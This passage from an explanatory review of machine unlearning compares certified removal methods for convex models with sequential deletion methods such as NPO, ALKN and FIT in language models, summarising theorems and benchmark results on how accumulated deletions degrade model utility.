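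Newton steps make this practical. A Newton step uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and close to the lowest point it roughly squares the error, so an error of 0.01 becomes something like 0.0001. Guo's correction is also a Newton step, but Shang and colleagues calculate theirs from the whole remaining slope, so it also corrects errors left by earlier deletions. They avoid inverting the Hessian by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates the step by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector.

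They proved that a fixed number of Newton steps per deletion is enough in each of four cases:

| Secret copy | What is certified | Newton steps per deletion | Noise on each weight | Largest extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Each release | 1 | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ |
| Kept | Whole sequence | 2 | $\sqrt{T}/n$ | $\sqrt{T}/n^{3/2}$ |
| Discarded | Each release | 2 | $1/n$ | $1/n^{3/2}$ |
| Discarded | Whole sequence | 3 | $\sqrt{T}/n$ | $\sqrt{T}/n^{3/2}$ |

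Here $n$ is the original number of samples, and the last two columns leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The extra loss is relative to an exactly retrained model, so it excludes any loss caused by having less data.

One Newton step reduces the error to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is small enough to certify single releases. But if the company removes a quarter of its data one sample at a time, $\sqrt{T}$ grows as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, so the noise needed for the whole sequence would stay the same size however large the dataset is. A second step reduces the error to about $1/n$, and the noise then shrinks as the dataset grows. If the company discards the secret copy, it needs one more step to correct for the noise in the published model. Where the table lists two or three steps, Shang and colleagues also constructed examples in which their method fails to reach the required accuracy with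 fewer steps.

The theorems cover regularized convex models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They assume that the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of samples, and that the samples are independent with normally distributed features. They hold when the company deletes any fixed share of the data less than the whole. Word counts in emails are not normally distributed, so the theorems don't cover the mail-filing program, although the method might still work on it.

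The experiments used simulated data that fit these assumptions, with 1,200 samples and 300 weights. Shang and colleagues deleted 300 samples, a quarter of the data, one by one and kept no secret copy. In ten runs that certified the whole sequence, three Newton steps were enough for all but 14 of the 3,000 deletions. In those 14 cases, the program continued with gradient descent until the model was accurate enough. Two methods that used gradient descent throughout needed 125 and 132 times as many arithmetic operations, on data whose stretched shape slows gradient descent.

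Another experiment tracked the error through the sequence. At the start of the 300th deletion, the model was $3{,}347\tau$ from the retrained reference, where $\tau$ is the permitted error. Most of this distance was noise from the previous release, since noise of $182\tau$ on each of 300 weights typically adds up to about $3{,}150\tau$. The first Newton step cut the distance to $139\tau$, and by the end of the update it was $0.028\tau$. This result is partly by design, because the program runs until the error is below $\tau$, but the errors inherited from earlier deletions did not keep it from getting there.

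The extra loss also fell as the dataset grew from 600 to 4,800 samples. Each doubling reduced it by about 63% when the noise was enough to certify single releases, and by 48% when it was enough for the whole sequence. Retrained models with the same noise had almost as much extra loss, which suggests that the noise caused most of it and accumulated error caused very little.

### Comparing with a run that lacked only one group

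The sequence guarantees described so far compare the model with one retrained without any of the deleted data. Benarroch and colleagues consider this needlessly strict when users leave independently of one another. By the hundredth request, the retrained model lacks a hundred users' data, and the company has to hide the influence of all of them at once.

They instead compare the model with the model from a run in which only the current group never took part. For the hundredth user, the company in that run trained without her data but still learned from the other 99 users and then removed them exactly as it did in reality. It carried out an empty deletion request in place of hers.

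Their method, CoSU, takes a fixed number of noisy training steps on the remaining data after each request. The two runs differ by only one group, however many others have already left, so the amount of noise depends on the size of that group and has an upper limit. Each later round of training also shrinks the effects of earlier requests. If one step leaves a fraction $c$ of the distance to the lowest point and each request gets $K$ steps, the loss after $r$ requests of limited size satisfies

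$$\mathcal{E}_r \le c^{Kr}\,\mathcal{E}_0 + B,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_0$ is a limit on the loss after the original training and $B$ does not depend on $r$. Both are measured relative to the best possible model for the data that remain. The first term disappears over time and the second stays constant, so the limit on the loss levels off.

Benarroch and colleagues tested CoSU on the digits in FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters labelled by writer. They trained a logistic regression on 279,306 images by 2,480 writers, using features from a network trained on other images. The model's initial accuracy was 88.4%. They then processed 100 requests with $\epsilon = 0.5$, each removing all of one writer's images.

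| Method | Steps per request | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSU | 5 | 81.0% | 77.4% |
| CoSU | 15 | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| CoSU | 31 | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| CoSU | 51 | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| Full retraining | 200 | 88.3% after the last request | – |
| Differential privacy, at most 34 images per writer | 0 | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Differential privacy, all images | 0 | 76.6% | 76.6% |

With 51 steps per request, which take a quarter of the computation of full retraining, CoSU lost about one percentage point on average. With only five steps the loss was much larger, because each writer's remaining influence was larger and took more noise to hide.

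The damage from a single request also faded. In another test, each request removed the data of up to three writers, as many as 390 images in total. A large request could temporarily lower accuracy to about 75% even with 51 steps per request, but average accuracy stayed at 86% or more.

Benarroch and colleagues argue that when unlearning is measured against a fully retrained model, the noise or the computation grows with every request. Their measurements show that the growth depends heavily on the method. They used three methods to process 50 requests, each to delete one image, and all three kept an accuracy of about 88.5%. Langevin unlearning, which uses noisy gradient descent for both training and unlearning, needed 474 more steps with each request and was slower than full retraining by the third. Neel's procedure stayed at about 340 steps and CoSU at 5.

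When each request covered all of one writer's samples, Neel's procedure still kept 88.5% accuracy, while CoSU reached 87.2% with 51 steps and 80.3% with 5. The weaker comparison saves much computation, but the accuracy loss can be kept bounded without it.

### What separate certificates leave out

CoSU's guarantee requires deletion requests to be independent of one another. If one woman's request prompts her colleagues to make their own, a run without her data but with their requests would never have happened. The company then has to treat them all as one group.

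This condition matters for sample-by-sample unlearning because the emails of one user are not independent requests. Benarroch and colleagues tested what happens when a company ignores it. They created an artificial user with 16 copies of one wrongly labelled image, and ran the procedure 1,024 times with this user and 1,024 times without. An attacker then tried to tell from the final model whether the user had ever been in the training data. On a scale where 0 means guesswork, the certificate allowed a score of up to 0.30. When they deleted all 16 images in one request, the attacker scored 0.15. When they split the images into two, four and eight requests with separate certificates, the score rose to 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91.

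The artificial user was close to the worst case, and the same attack on a real writer's images never scored above 0.14, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case. A company that removes a user's emails one by one can certify the removals jointly by adding more noise. If all the requests in a long sequence are certified together, the noise in the model eventually has to be about 1.6 times as large with 51 steps per request, and about 11 times as large with 5.

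The company must also withdraw each old model when it publishes a new one, because CoSU certifies only single releases. It can do this if the model runs on its own servers, but not if people have downloaded it. Shang's pathwise certification covers every release in the sequence, so it doesn't require the company to withdraw old models.

Finally, the separate certificates do not combine into one. After a hundred requests, the company can say of each user that the model would be much the same if she had never taken part, but this doesn't show that the model resembles one retrained without all hundred, because traces too faint to reveal any one user could together reveal the group.

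Both recent methods also assume that nobody chooses what to delete after looking at the published model. Real users may do that, for instance after seeing the model complete their own phone number. The guarantees for Neel and colleagues' basic procedure do cover such requests.

### Why the proofs stop at convex models

For strongly convex models, errors need not grow with the number of deletions. Accuracy need not keep falling beyond the effect of having less data, and later requests need not take much more computation than earlier ones. Errors do accumulate under Guo's method, because of how it updates the model. The company still loses some accuracy to noise and must compute an update for every request.

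These results depend on the loss curving upward around its lowest point. One deletion then moves that point only slightly, training steps pull the weights back towards it, and a small slope proves that the weights are close to it. If the loss is convex but flat at the bottom, a company can add a penalty to make it curve. The penalty reduces accuracy somewhat, and with it the method of Neel and colleagues needs the secret copy, which it could otherwise do without.

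The loss of a deep network has many low points, so retraining after a deletion may lead to one far from the current weights. A slope of zero does not show which low point the model has reached. Guo, Shang, Benarroch and their respective colleagues all leave deep networks to future work. Binchi Zhang and others have a method for deep networks that handles sequences of removals, but Benarroch and colleagues note that it adds noise only to the final model, so the models released earlier have no certificate.

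The experiments on photographs and handwriting used deep networks only as fixed feature extractors. The certificates cover just the linear model on top, which is enough if the network learned from public images that nobody will ask to delete. When the network has to learn from private data, Guo and colleagues suggest training it with differential privacy and adding a linear model that supports certified removal. On photographs of house numbers, with $\epsilon$ at about 0.1 and enough noise for ten removals, this gave an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

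Computation is another obstacle because each step in the procedures of Neel, Shang and Benarroch passes over all the remaining data. That is reasonable for a small classifier that needs 200 passes to train. The company's language model was trained in only three passes over its emails, so even five steps would take longer than retraining.

The updates that take little enough compute for companies to run on language models also lack the property that keeps errors bounded in the proofs. Gradient ascent doesn't pull the model towards the retrained reference, so it doesn't correct the errors left by earlier updates. A retain-set penalty adds some of that pull, but none of these theorems guarantees that it is enough to keep the errors bounded.

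## Why do language models lose general ability as deletions accumulate, and how much?

No one has proven a limit on accumulated errors in language models, so researchers have to measure the damage. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, distinguish two kinds. Accumulative decline is the sum of the losses that each deletion causes by itself, which would stay about the same from one deletion to the next. Cascading degradation is an extra loss that comes from overlap between requests and makes later deletions more harmful. Earlier deletions weaken the model's memory of data that nobody has yet asked to delete, so when a request for that data arrives, an update of the usual strength changes the model too much.

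### Updates with no natural stopping point

The updates in gradient ascent never settle down because the loss has no lower bound. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove this for a logistic regression whose samples overlap little, showing that the slope of the loss always stays above a fixed positive value and that every step lowers the loss by at least a fixed amount. Ordinary training settles down because its loss cannot fall below zero.

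NPO's loss does have a lower bound. NPO also damps the updates for text the model has already forgotten, but in a long sequence of deletions, how well this works depends on which model the company uses for comparison. If it compares each email's probability with the probability at the start of the current request, the damping factor resets to one with each request, so even an email that earlier deletions have half erased initially gets an undamped update. If it keeps comparing with the original model, the half-erased email gets a weaker update from the start.

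Each deletion request also moves the weights further from their original trained values. They move much further if the updates all point in the same direction than if the directions are unrelated, because unrelated updates partly cancel out.

Random drift in a model's weights may do little harm. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 2% to a model's weights, its score for completing general text fell only from 0.764 to 0.732, and its scores on two narrower tests hardly changed. Unlearning updates probably do more damage because they move the weights in directions that make the model worse at predicting text.

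### Words that many requests share

Deletion requests to the same company are likely to change its model in similar ways. Most departing users will have ended their emails with phrases such as "Kind regards", and each deletion makes those words less probable along with the private content. If each deletion cuts the probability of "regards" after "Kind" by 5%, a hundred deletions cut it to 0.6% of its original value, whereas a retrained model would still complete the phrase.

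Xu and colleagues argue that this is one of the main reasons models collapse under repeated requests. The model ends up suppressing common words instead of particular facts, and once those words become improbable, it can't write normally about anything. Their evidence that shared words become improbable is an estimated curve rather than measured word probabilities. They tested the effect indirectly by switching off FIT's filter for text similar to earlier requests. After 300 requests, the score on retained data was 0.63 without the filter and 0.71 with it, where 1 means that the model matches one trained only on the retained data. The difference is modest, though FIT's other safeguards may have limited the harm.

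A retain-set penalty should help here, because ordinary retained text contains the same common phrases, and training on it raises their probability again. Without such protection, an attacker could damage a model by sending a stream of near-identical deletion requests, which Xu and colleagues compare to a denial-of-service attack.

### Data the model has half forgotten before its turn

Earlier deletions can also erase part of what a later request targets. In logistic regression, the gradient ascent update for a sample is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If $p$ is 0.9, this factor is 0.1. If an earlier deletion has already lowered $p$ to 0.5, the factor is 0.5, so the first update is five times as large even though there is less left to forget.

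Wuerkaixi and colleagues turn this into a proof about two similar sets of samples with the same labels. They compare two ways of unlearning the second set, both with $T$ steps of gradient ascent on $n$ samples. One starts from the original model, and the other from a model that has just unlearned the first set. They show that

$$\|\Delta\theta_{\text{after first}}\| > \|\Delta\theta_{\text{alone}}\| + T C\sqrt{n},$$

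where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights while the model unlearns the second set, and $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the data. The double bars measure a change in the weights by how much it alters the model's scores for the samples. In plain words, unlearning the second set moves the model further if it has already unlearned a similar one, and the excess grows with the number of steps.

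The proof concerns how far the model moves, not how much ability it loses. It also assumes that both runs take the same number of steps. A company that stopped once the model had forgotten enough would take fewer steps on half-forgotten data and could avoid some of the excess. Unlike the proof, language-model experiments usually use Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients. A larger forgetting gradient therefore doesn't produce a proportionally larger step, but it can still outweigh the retain-set penalty.

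Task vectors have a similar problem, although they use ordinary training, where the loss has a lower bound. To make a task vector, the company trains the model further on the emails it wants to remove and records how the weights change. It then subtracts that change from the weights it started with. If the model has already partly forgotten the emails, it has more to relearn, so the change the company subtracts may be larger.

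Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested a language model for cascading degradation by removing five groups of invented authors from TOFU in sequence, using NPO with a retain-set penalty. The probability of correct answers about each later group had already fallen substantially before that group was removed. They then removed each group separately from the original model, adjusting the training so that the model forgot about as much as it had in the sequence. At equal forgetting, sequential deletions reduced utility more than separate ones, and the loss from each deletion grew as the sequence went on. Removing all the groups up to a given point in one operation, again at equal forgetting, caused only a mild decline.

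These experiments show that earlier deletions make later ones more harmful, but over-unlearning data that the model has already partly forgotten may be only part of the reason. A model that has lost some ability might also be easier to damage, so that even an update of the right strength does more harm.

Similarity between requests also seems to matter. In another test, Wuerkaixi and colleagues alternated between deleting news articles and Harry Potter books. Removing a book after a set of news articles did less damage than removing one book right after another. At the third request, which returned to news, the older methods lost much more general ability. The researchers attribute this to overlap with the first set of articles, but a third request might have been harmful whatever its subject.

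### Twenty authors in five requests

The most complete results come from TOFU with Phi-1.5, a small language model. Each request removed four authors, or 80 question-answer pairs, so five requests removed a tenth of the 200 authors. Wuerkaixi and colleagues measured forgetting by how much the model's answers about the deleted authors overlapped with the correct answers. They treated an overlap of about 0.35 as sufficient forgetting. Their utility score combines results on retained authors, real authors, world facts and general text.

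| Method | Overlap, first group | Overlap, fifth group | Utility after 1 request | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain-set penalty | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.477 | 0.349 | 0.081 |
| NPO with a retain-set penalty | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.482 | 0.381 | 0.184 |
| NPO alone | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.484 | 0.465 | 0.382 |
| Task vectors | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.483 | 0.387 | 0.296 |
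| Training to prefer "I don't know", with a retain-set penalty | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.504 | 0.360 | 0.336 |

NPO with a retain-set penalty lost almost two-thirds of the original utility, and gradient ascent with the same penalty lost about 85%. Zhang and colleagues had removed the same share of TOFU's author profiles in one operation, using NPO with a penalty, and kept most of the model's utility. But they used a different model, so comparing the two results doesn't directly test the effect of the deletion schedule.

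Under NPO with the penalty, the first request reduced utility by 0.041 and the fifth reduced it by another 0.125. Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, after every request because most methods otherwise broke down at the second or third. The fifth request did about three times as much damage as the first, even though its learning rate was a sixteenth as high.

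NPO alone appears to preserve utility much better, but it caused less forgetting. After its first request, the overlap was still 0.84, compared with 0.38 with the penalty. The later groups support the idea of half-forgetting, because the overlap fell with every new group even though the learning rate was shrinking. Earlier deletions had probably already caused much of the forgetting.

The damage slowed under some methods. Training the model to prefer "I don't know" lowered utility by 0.083 at the third request but only 0.005 at the fifth, and task vectors also did less damage at the fifth request than at the third. The falling learning rate may explain part of this. A lower bound on the loss is clearly not enough to prevent decline, since every method in the table except gradient ascent has one.

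The lowest scores may also overstate how much ability the model lost. The utility score is a harmonic mean, so one very poor result can pull it down almost by itself. For example, a model that scores 0.6 on two tests and 0.03 on a third has a harmonic mean of 0.08.

Larger models may lose less utility. Under SO-NPO, a version of NPO that uses the curvature of the loss, the utility of Phi-1.5 fell from 0.494 after the first request to 0.300 after the fifth. The utility of Llama-2-7B ranged from 0.450 to 0.543 over the sequence.

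### Removing books and news articles

Deleting long texts can do even more damage. Wuerkaixi and colleagues removed three Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B, one book per request, and tested the model on book facts it was supposed to keep and on general text. With NPO, both scores fell to zero, whether the retain-set penalty trained the model on retained text or discouraged it from changing its predictions for that text. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained text did slightly better, scoring 0.117 on retained facts and 0.198 on general text, down from 0.694 and 0.764.

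Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO drifts more slowly in logistic regression, but this gave it no advantage here. Wuerkaixi and colleagues attribute the more severe cascading degradation to the close connections between the books. How much the model forgot probably also matters. NPO reduced the overlap with the deleted text from 0.98 to about 0.16, while SO-NPO and WAGLE, which updates only selected weights, reduced it only to about 0.3 and kept more than half of both utility scores.

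*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the previous year, had already raised this problem, using news articles. It tested eight unlearning methods on language models with seven billion weights, and measured utility by asking the models questions about articles they should remember. The first set to be removed contained 0.8 million tokens (words or parts of words).

One request of this size reduced utility to zero under both gradient ascent and NPO when they had no retain-set penalty. With a penalty, the methods left utility 17% to 50% below the retrained model's. Having less data explains almost none of this loss, because the retrained model scored 55.0 and the original 55.2.

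Lee and colleagues then tested gradient ascent and NPO, with and without penalties, on larger forget sets. Utility fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. In a separate test, they divided the 3.3 million tokens into four equal parts and removed them one after another. Utility tended to fall significantly as they removed more parts.

They concluded that existing methods could not handle a series of deletion requests. The benchmark showed that repeated large deletions are harmful, but the total amount of deleted text rises in both tests, so the decline over four requests could come from the amount deleted as well as from splitting the deletions into separate requests.

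### Losses on unrelated subjects

A retain-set penalty may protect only the kinds of text it covers. In *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) made Llama-2-7B unlearn questions on four subjects in turn: biology (1,192 samples), physics (595), chemistry (403) and economics (237). The retain set consisted of questions on other subjects from the same collection. They also tested the model on two other collections, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA, which were not part of any unlearning request.

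Two of the methods caused a sharp drop in accuracy on both CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA after the first request. Two milder methods, which trained the model to give refusals or random answers, did less damage at each step, but by the fourth request accuracy had still fallen by about 20% on CommonsenseQA and 30% on OpenbookQA. Some of the larger loss on OpenbookQA may come from knowledge that overlaps with the deleted subjects, because it contains elementary science questions, such as what poison harms. Gao and colleagues, however, describe the subjects of both collections as seemingly irrelevant to the deleted data.

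Accuracy also fell more when there was less retain data. When Gao and colleagues cut the retain set to about 1,000 questions, some methods began to reduce accuracy on the retained science questions after the four requests. With about 250, every method reduced it significantly. A company that no longer has most of its training emails could therefore see larger losses than those measured in experiments with plentiful retain data.

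Other experiments in the same study found much smaller losses. One of the milder methods processed three TOFU requests, with 40, 200 and 400 question-answer pairs. Accuracy on the last forget set fell from 85.3% to 34.5%, but only from 89.0% to 86.7% on questions about real authors and from 86.3% to 84.2% on world facts. On the same requests, plain gradient ascent kept 86% accuracy on real authors after the first but scored zero on both sets of general questions after the second, so the difference comes from the method.

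### Three hundred requests for one record each

Most of this evidence concerns a few large requests. Xu and colleagues note that earlier studies of sequential unlearning in language models typically used fewer than ten. The way each study measures utility also varies:

| Source | Requests | Removed each time | Measure of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4 | About 0.8 million tokens | Answers about retained news |
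| Gao and colleagues | 3 or 4 | 40 to 1,192 samples | Accuracy on related and unrelated questions |
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues, TOFU | 5 | 80 question-answer pairs | Harmonic mean of several scores |
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues, Harry Potter | 3 | One book | Overlap with expected answers and text |
| Xu and colleagues | 300 | One record | Similarity to a reference model, and standard tests |

At 200 tokens per email, one of the news requests is the size of about 4,000 emails, so a model's response to four such requests is a poor guide to what would happen if a company removed four emails, or even 400.

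Removing samples one at a time could harm the model less, because each request contains less to forget, or more, because it may require many more updates. In the TOFU experiment, five passes over 80 question-answer pairs take about 15 updates in batches of up to 32, but would take 400 with each pair processed separately. Adam's steps are roughly similar in size whether a batch contains one sample or 32, so the weights could drift much further unless the company lowered the learning rate.

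Only Xu and colleagues tested long sequences of single-sample requests. They fine-tuned several models on 600 synthetic records of personal information, copyrighted material and harmful text, then removed up to half of the records one at a time. They also trained a reference model on only the retained records, as a substitute for full retraining.

Under plain gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell steeply within the first 25 of 100 requests, on both the deleted and the retained records. A single unlearning operation hardly changed accuracy, but Xu and colleagues do not state how many records it removed, so the comparison doesn't show that deleting 100 records in one batch would have been harmless. The sequential result is still strong evidence against using plain gradient ascent. After 300 requests, the model scored 24.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is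 about chance level, and it solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

The damage was much smaller under NPO with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data:

| Model | Similarity on retained records, 60 requests | 300 requests | MMLU, reference | MMLU, 300 requests | GSM8K, reference | GSM8K, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 47.3% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 21.2% |
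| Llama-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 66.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.65 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 76.4% | 62.2% |
| Yi-6B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 64.0% | 57.4% | 38.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.60 | 80.0% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 73.1% |

After 300 single-record deletions, general knowledge scores had fallen by 1 to 7 percentage points and mathematics scores by 6 to 14. These losses are serious for a commercial model but far from a collapse.

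The decline also slowed, whereas on TOFU it accelerated. Assuming similarity to the reference model on retained records started at 1, it fell by 0.14 to 0.32 over the first 60 requests and by 0.03 to 0.14 over the next 240. In one case, when Xu and colleagues combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained records, Llama-3-8B's similarity score rose from 0.01 after 60 requests to 0.48 after 300. The repeated training may have restored some of what earlier updates had destroyed.

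However, NPO with the penalty did not forget perfectly. After 300 requests, its similarity to the reference model on the deleted records ranged from 0.59 to 0.89 across the five models. Some of the utility it preserved may therefore come from incomplete or uneven forgetting, as with plain NPO on TOFU.

How much ability a model appears to have lost can depend on the utility measure. After 300 requests under plain NPO, Llama-3-8B scored 58.4% on MMLU, compared with 66.0% for the reference model, but only 0.09 for similarity on retained records, which suggests a nearly total loss. MMLU tests knowledge from the model's original training, while the similarity score tests synthetic records it had learned shortly before. The similarity score is also the product of three measures, so one very low result is enough to bring it close to zero.

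The results on single records are the most relevant to a company deleting emails one at a time. They show that plain gradient ascent can ruin a model within a few dozen requests, and that a retain-set penalty can keep much of its general ability through hundreds. Xu and colleagues did not report results for removing the same 300 records in one operation with the same methods, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss comes from deleting them one at a time.

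## Can sequential unlearning be repaired instead of replaced?

Crude unlearning methods may cause the performance loss, and removing data sequentially may only reveal it. Gradient ascent has no stopping point, and neither it nor NPO tracks which weights earlier requests changed. In convex models, a better update rule is enough to stop errors from growing. If the same were true of language models, a company could keep deleting emails one at a time and would only have to change its unlearning method.

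More refined methods for single requests don't solve the problem. In the five-request TOFU experiment by Wuerkaixi and colleagues, WAGLE and SO-NPO reduced the utility of Phi-1.5 from 0.524 to about 0.30, hardly better than plain task vectors. EUL, which adds small unlearning layers to the model, kept utility at 0.394, but the model's answers about the last group of authors still had an overlap of 0.51 with the correct ones, well above the target of 0.35. The more successful repairs adjust each update to account for the changes made by earlier requests.

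### How ALKN adjusts to earlier requests

Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method, adaptive localization of knowledge negation (ALKN), subtracts 0.8 times a task vector for each request. It also changes the training that produces the vector so that later requests do less damage.

Soft labels reduce the effect of words that the model has already half forgotten. Before training, ALKN records the probability $p$ that the current model gives to each correct word. It then multiplies that word's loss by

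$$\tilde{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(p-1)}},$$

where $s$ is 10 in the experiments. A word the model is certain of gets a factor of 0.5. At $p = 0.9$ the factor is 0.27, and at $p = 0.5$ it is only 0.007, about 75 times smaller than for a certain word. This offsets the larger gradients that half-forgotten words would otherwise have. Because ALKN trains with Adam, the factors probably matter most when a request mixes remembered and half-forgotten words. If the model had forgotten every word equally, Adam would undo much of the reduction.

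ALKN uses a mask to limit which weights a request can change. It gives every weight a score and updates the scores during training to keep the loss on the retain set low and to avoid weights that earlier requests changed substantially. All the weights can change at the start of a request. A score threshold then rises until only the 30% with the highest scores can change. Weights that matter little to the request therefore get a small early adjustment and stay fixed afterwards.

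Some requests will still involve weights that ALKN changed for an earlier request. It gives those weights a lower learning rate to avoid repeating the change.

The masks cannot prevent many requests from changing the same weights. If each request ends with 30% of the weights active, three requests can use entirely different weights, but a fourth has to reuse some. Even if each request's 30% were chosen at random, ten requests would cover 97% of the model. ALKN's record of changed weights would then be little help in determining which ones to avoid, and the lower learning rate would apply to almost all weights.

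### How much utility ALKN saves

ALKN ended the five TOFU requests with a utility of 0.453, compared with 0.184 for NPO with a retain-set penalty. Both methods made the model forget the fifth group of authors about equally, with overlaps of 0.33 and 0.32. ALKN therefore avoided about four-fifths of the utility loss that NPO caused. ALKN's utility fell by only 0.005 and 0.004 in the last two requests, whereas NPO's fell the most at the end.

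Wuerkaixi and colleagues put ALKN's loss at less than 0.06, but they count from the model after the first request. The loss from the original model is 0.07, which means that ALKN kept 87% of the original utility. They also tested versions of ALKN with one component missing:

| Version | Utility after 1 request | After 3 | After 5 | Overlap, fifth group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ALKN | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.33 |
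| Without soft labels | 0.502 | 0.417 | 0.335 | 0.23 |
| Without masks | 0.505 | 0.444 | 0.389 | 0.31 |
| Without lower learning rates | 0.513 | 0.452 | 0.377 | 0.25 |

Removing the soft labels did the most harm, which fits the idea that over-unlearning half-forgotten data causes much of the damage. But the version without soft labels and the one without lower learning rates also forgot considerably more than the complete method, so subtracting a smaller part of the task vector might have recovered some of their utility. The evidence is clearest for the masks, because removing them lowered utility by 0.064 and hardly changed forgetting.

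ALKN also did well on Llama-2-7B, where utility stayed between 0.508 and 0.557 over the five requests. The lowest values for WAGLE and SO-NPO were 0.472 and 0.450.

Whole books remained difficult to unlearn. After just three requests, in which ALKN removed three Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B, the model's score on the book facts it was supposed to keep fell by about a third, from 0.694 to 0.459. Its score on general text fell by more than a quarter, from 0.764 to 0.562. ALKN still did far better than NPO, which forgot about as much and scored zero on both.

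### How FIT handles a request

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT*, attribute the collapse of language models to overlapping requests, unstable updates and weights that move too far. Their method has a safeguard against each, and applies them to every new request in this order:

1. **Filtering.** FIT divides the text into chunks and uses a separate language model to compare each chunk with the text it has already removed. It unlearns any chunk that differs enough from earlier text. If a chunk is similar, FIT measures the main model's loss on the request with and without it. It unlearns the chunk if the loss changes noticeably and skips it otherwise.
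2. **Choosing a method.** FIT calculates how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the text's numerical representation. If the sensitivity is low, it uses a harsh method, such as training the model on random answers. For medium sensitivity it uses NPO, and for high sensitivity it uses NPO with a retain-set penalty.
3. **Choosing layers.** FIT switches off each layer of the model in turn and measures how much the loss on the request changes. It then updates only the layers with the largest effect. Eight layers gave the best balance between utility and resistance to recovery of the deleted data.

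In symbols, the sensitivity score for a text $x$ with numerical representation $E(x)$ is

$$\mathrm{IMP}(x) = \big\|\nabla_{E(x)} L(x)\big\|_2,$$

where $L$ is the loss. Xu and colleagues prove that this score limits how much the loss can change when the representation changes slightly. They don't claim that it measures how well the model has memorized the text, which would take too much computation to estimate for every request. They use the gentlest method where the score is high because a harsh update could do the most damage there, and they accept that slight traces of the text may remain. A user whose email gets a high score may therefore get a weaker deletion than one whose email gets a low score.

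Choosing a method for each request seems to matter most. When Xu and colleagues removed this step, both forgetting and performance on retained records deteriorated sooner and more sharply than when they removed either of the other two steps. Performance declined more gradually without the filter, and removing the choice of layers caused moderate but consistent losses.

### Three hundred deletions with little loss

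Xu and colleagues tested FIT on models of up to 14 billion parameters, using the same sequences of 300 single-record requests where plain gradient ascent had ruined every model. They also ran ALKN on these sequences. The table shows the results for three models after the last request, with similarity again measured against the reference model.

| Model | Method | Similarity on deleted records | Similarity on retained records | MMLU | GSM8K |
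|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Reference | 1 | 1 | 47.3% | 27.3% |
| | NPO with a penalty | 0.89 | 0.82 | 42.7% | 21.2% |
| | ALKN | 0.76 | 0.73 | 45.3% | 24.8% |
| | FIT | 0.94 | 0.98 | 47.0% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reference | 1 | 1 | 67.0% | 76.4% |
| | NPO with a penalty | 0.61 | 0.65 | 65.9% | 62.2% |
| | ALKN | 0.71 | 0.70 | 58.0% | 60.6% |
| | FIT | 0.82 | 0.78 | 66.5% | 65.1% |
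| Yi-6B | Reference | 1 | 1 | 64.0% | 38.4% |
| | NPO with a penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 | 57.4% | 31.9% |
| | ALKN | 0.76 | 0.74 | 58.5% | 32.1% |
| | FIT | 0.91 | 0.82 | 63.5% | 37.6% |

On Llama-2-7B-chat and Yi-6B, FIT kept both general knowledge and mathematics within one percentage point of the reference. This is the best evidence that removing samples one at a time does not have to ruin a language model. But on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics fell 11 points with FIT, only three fewer than with NPO with a penalty.

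The similarity scores are harder to interpret. A score of 0.82 on deleted records means the model's combined result differs from the reference by 18%, but the difference could come from too little forgetting or too much. The scores on retained records may also be too high because the penalty appears to use the same records, a problem that MMLU and GSM8K don't have.

ALKN did not collapse over the 300 requests, even though its masks must have run out of unused weights early on. After that, its soft labels and lower learning rates may have been mainly what prevented collapse, but Xu and colleagues did not test its components separately. On Llama-2-7B-chat, NPO with a penalty on both deleted and retained records matched the reference better than ALKN did, although ALKN had clearly beaten NPO on TOFU. A method that performs better at unlearning five groups of authors may therefore do less well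 at unlearning hundreds of single records.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, FIT used 42 GB of GPU memory, about half as much as NPO with a penalty. ALKN needs far more, partly because it stores a gradient on retained data for every weight. Wuerkaixi and colleagues suggest keeping only the signs of the larger gradients to save memory.

Xu and colleagues do not report how long FIT takes per request. Testing every layer of a 32-layer model requires 33 passes over the text, one with the complete model and one with each layer switched off. These passes don't update any weights, so the testing should add little computation for a single email, but for a long document it could take longer than the update itself.

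### When a filter skips personal data

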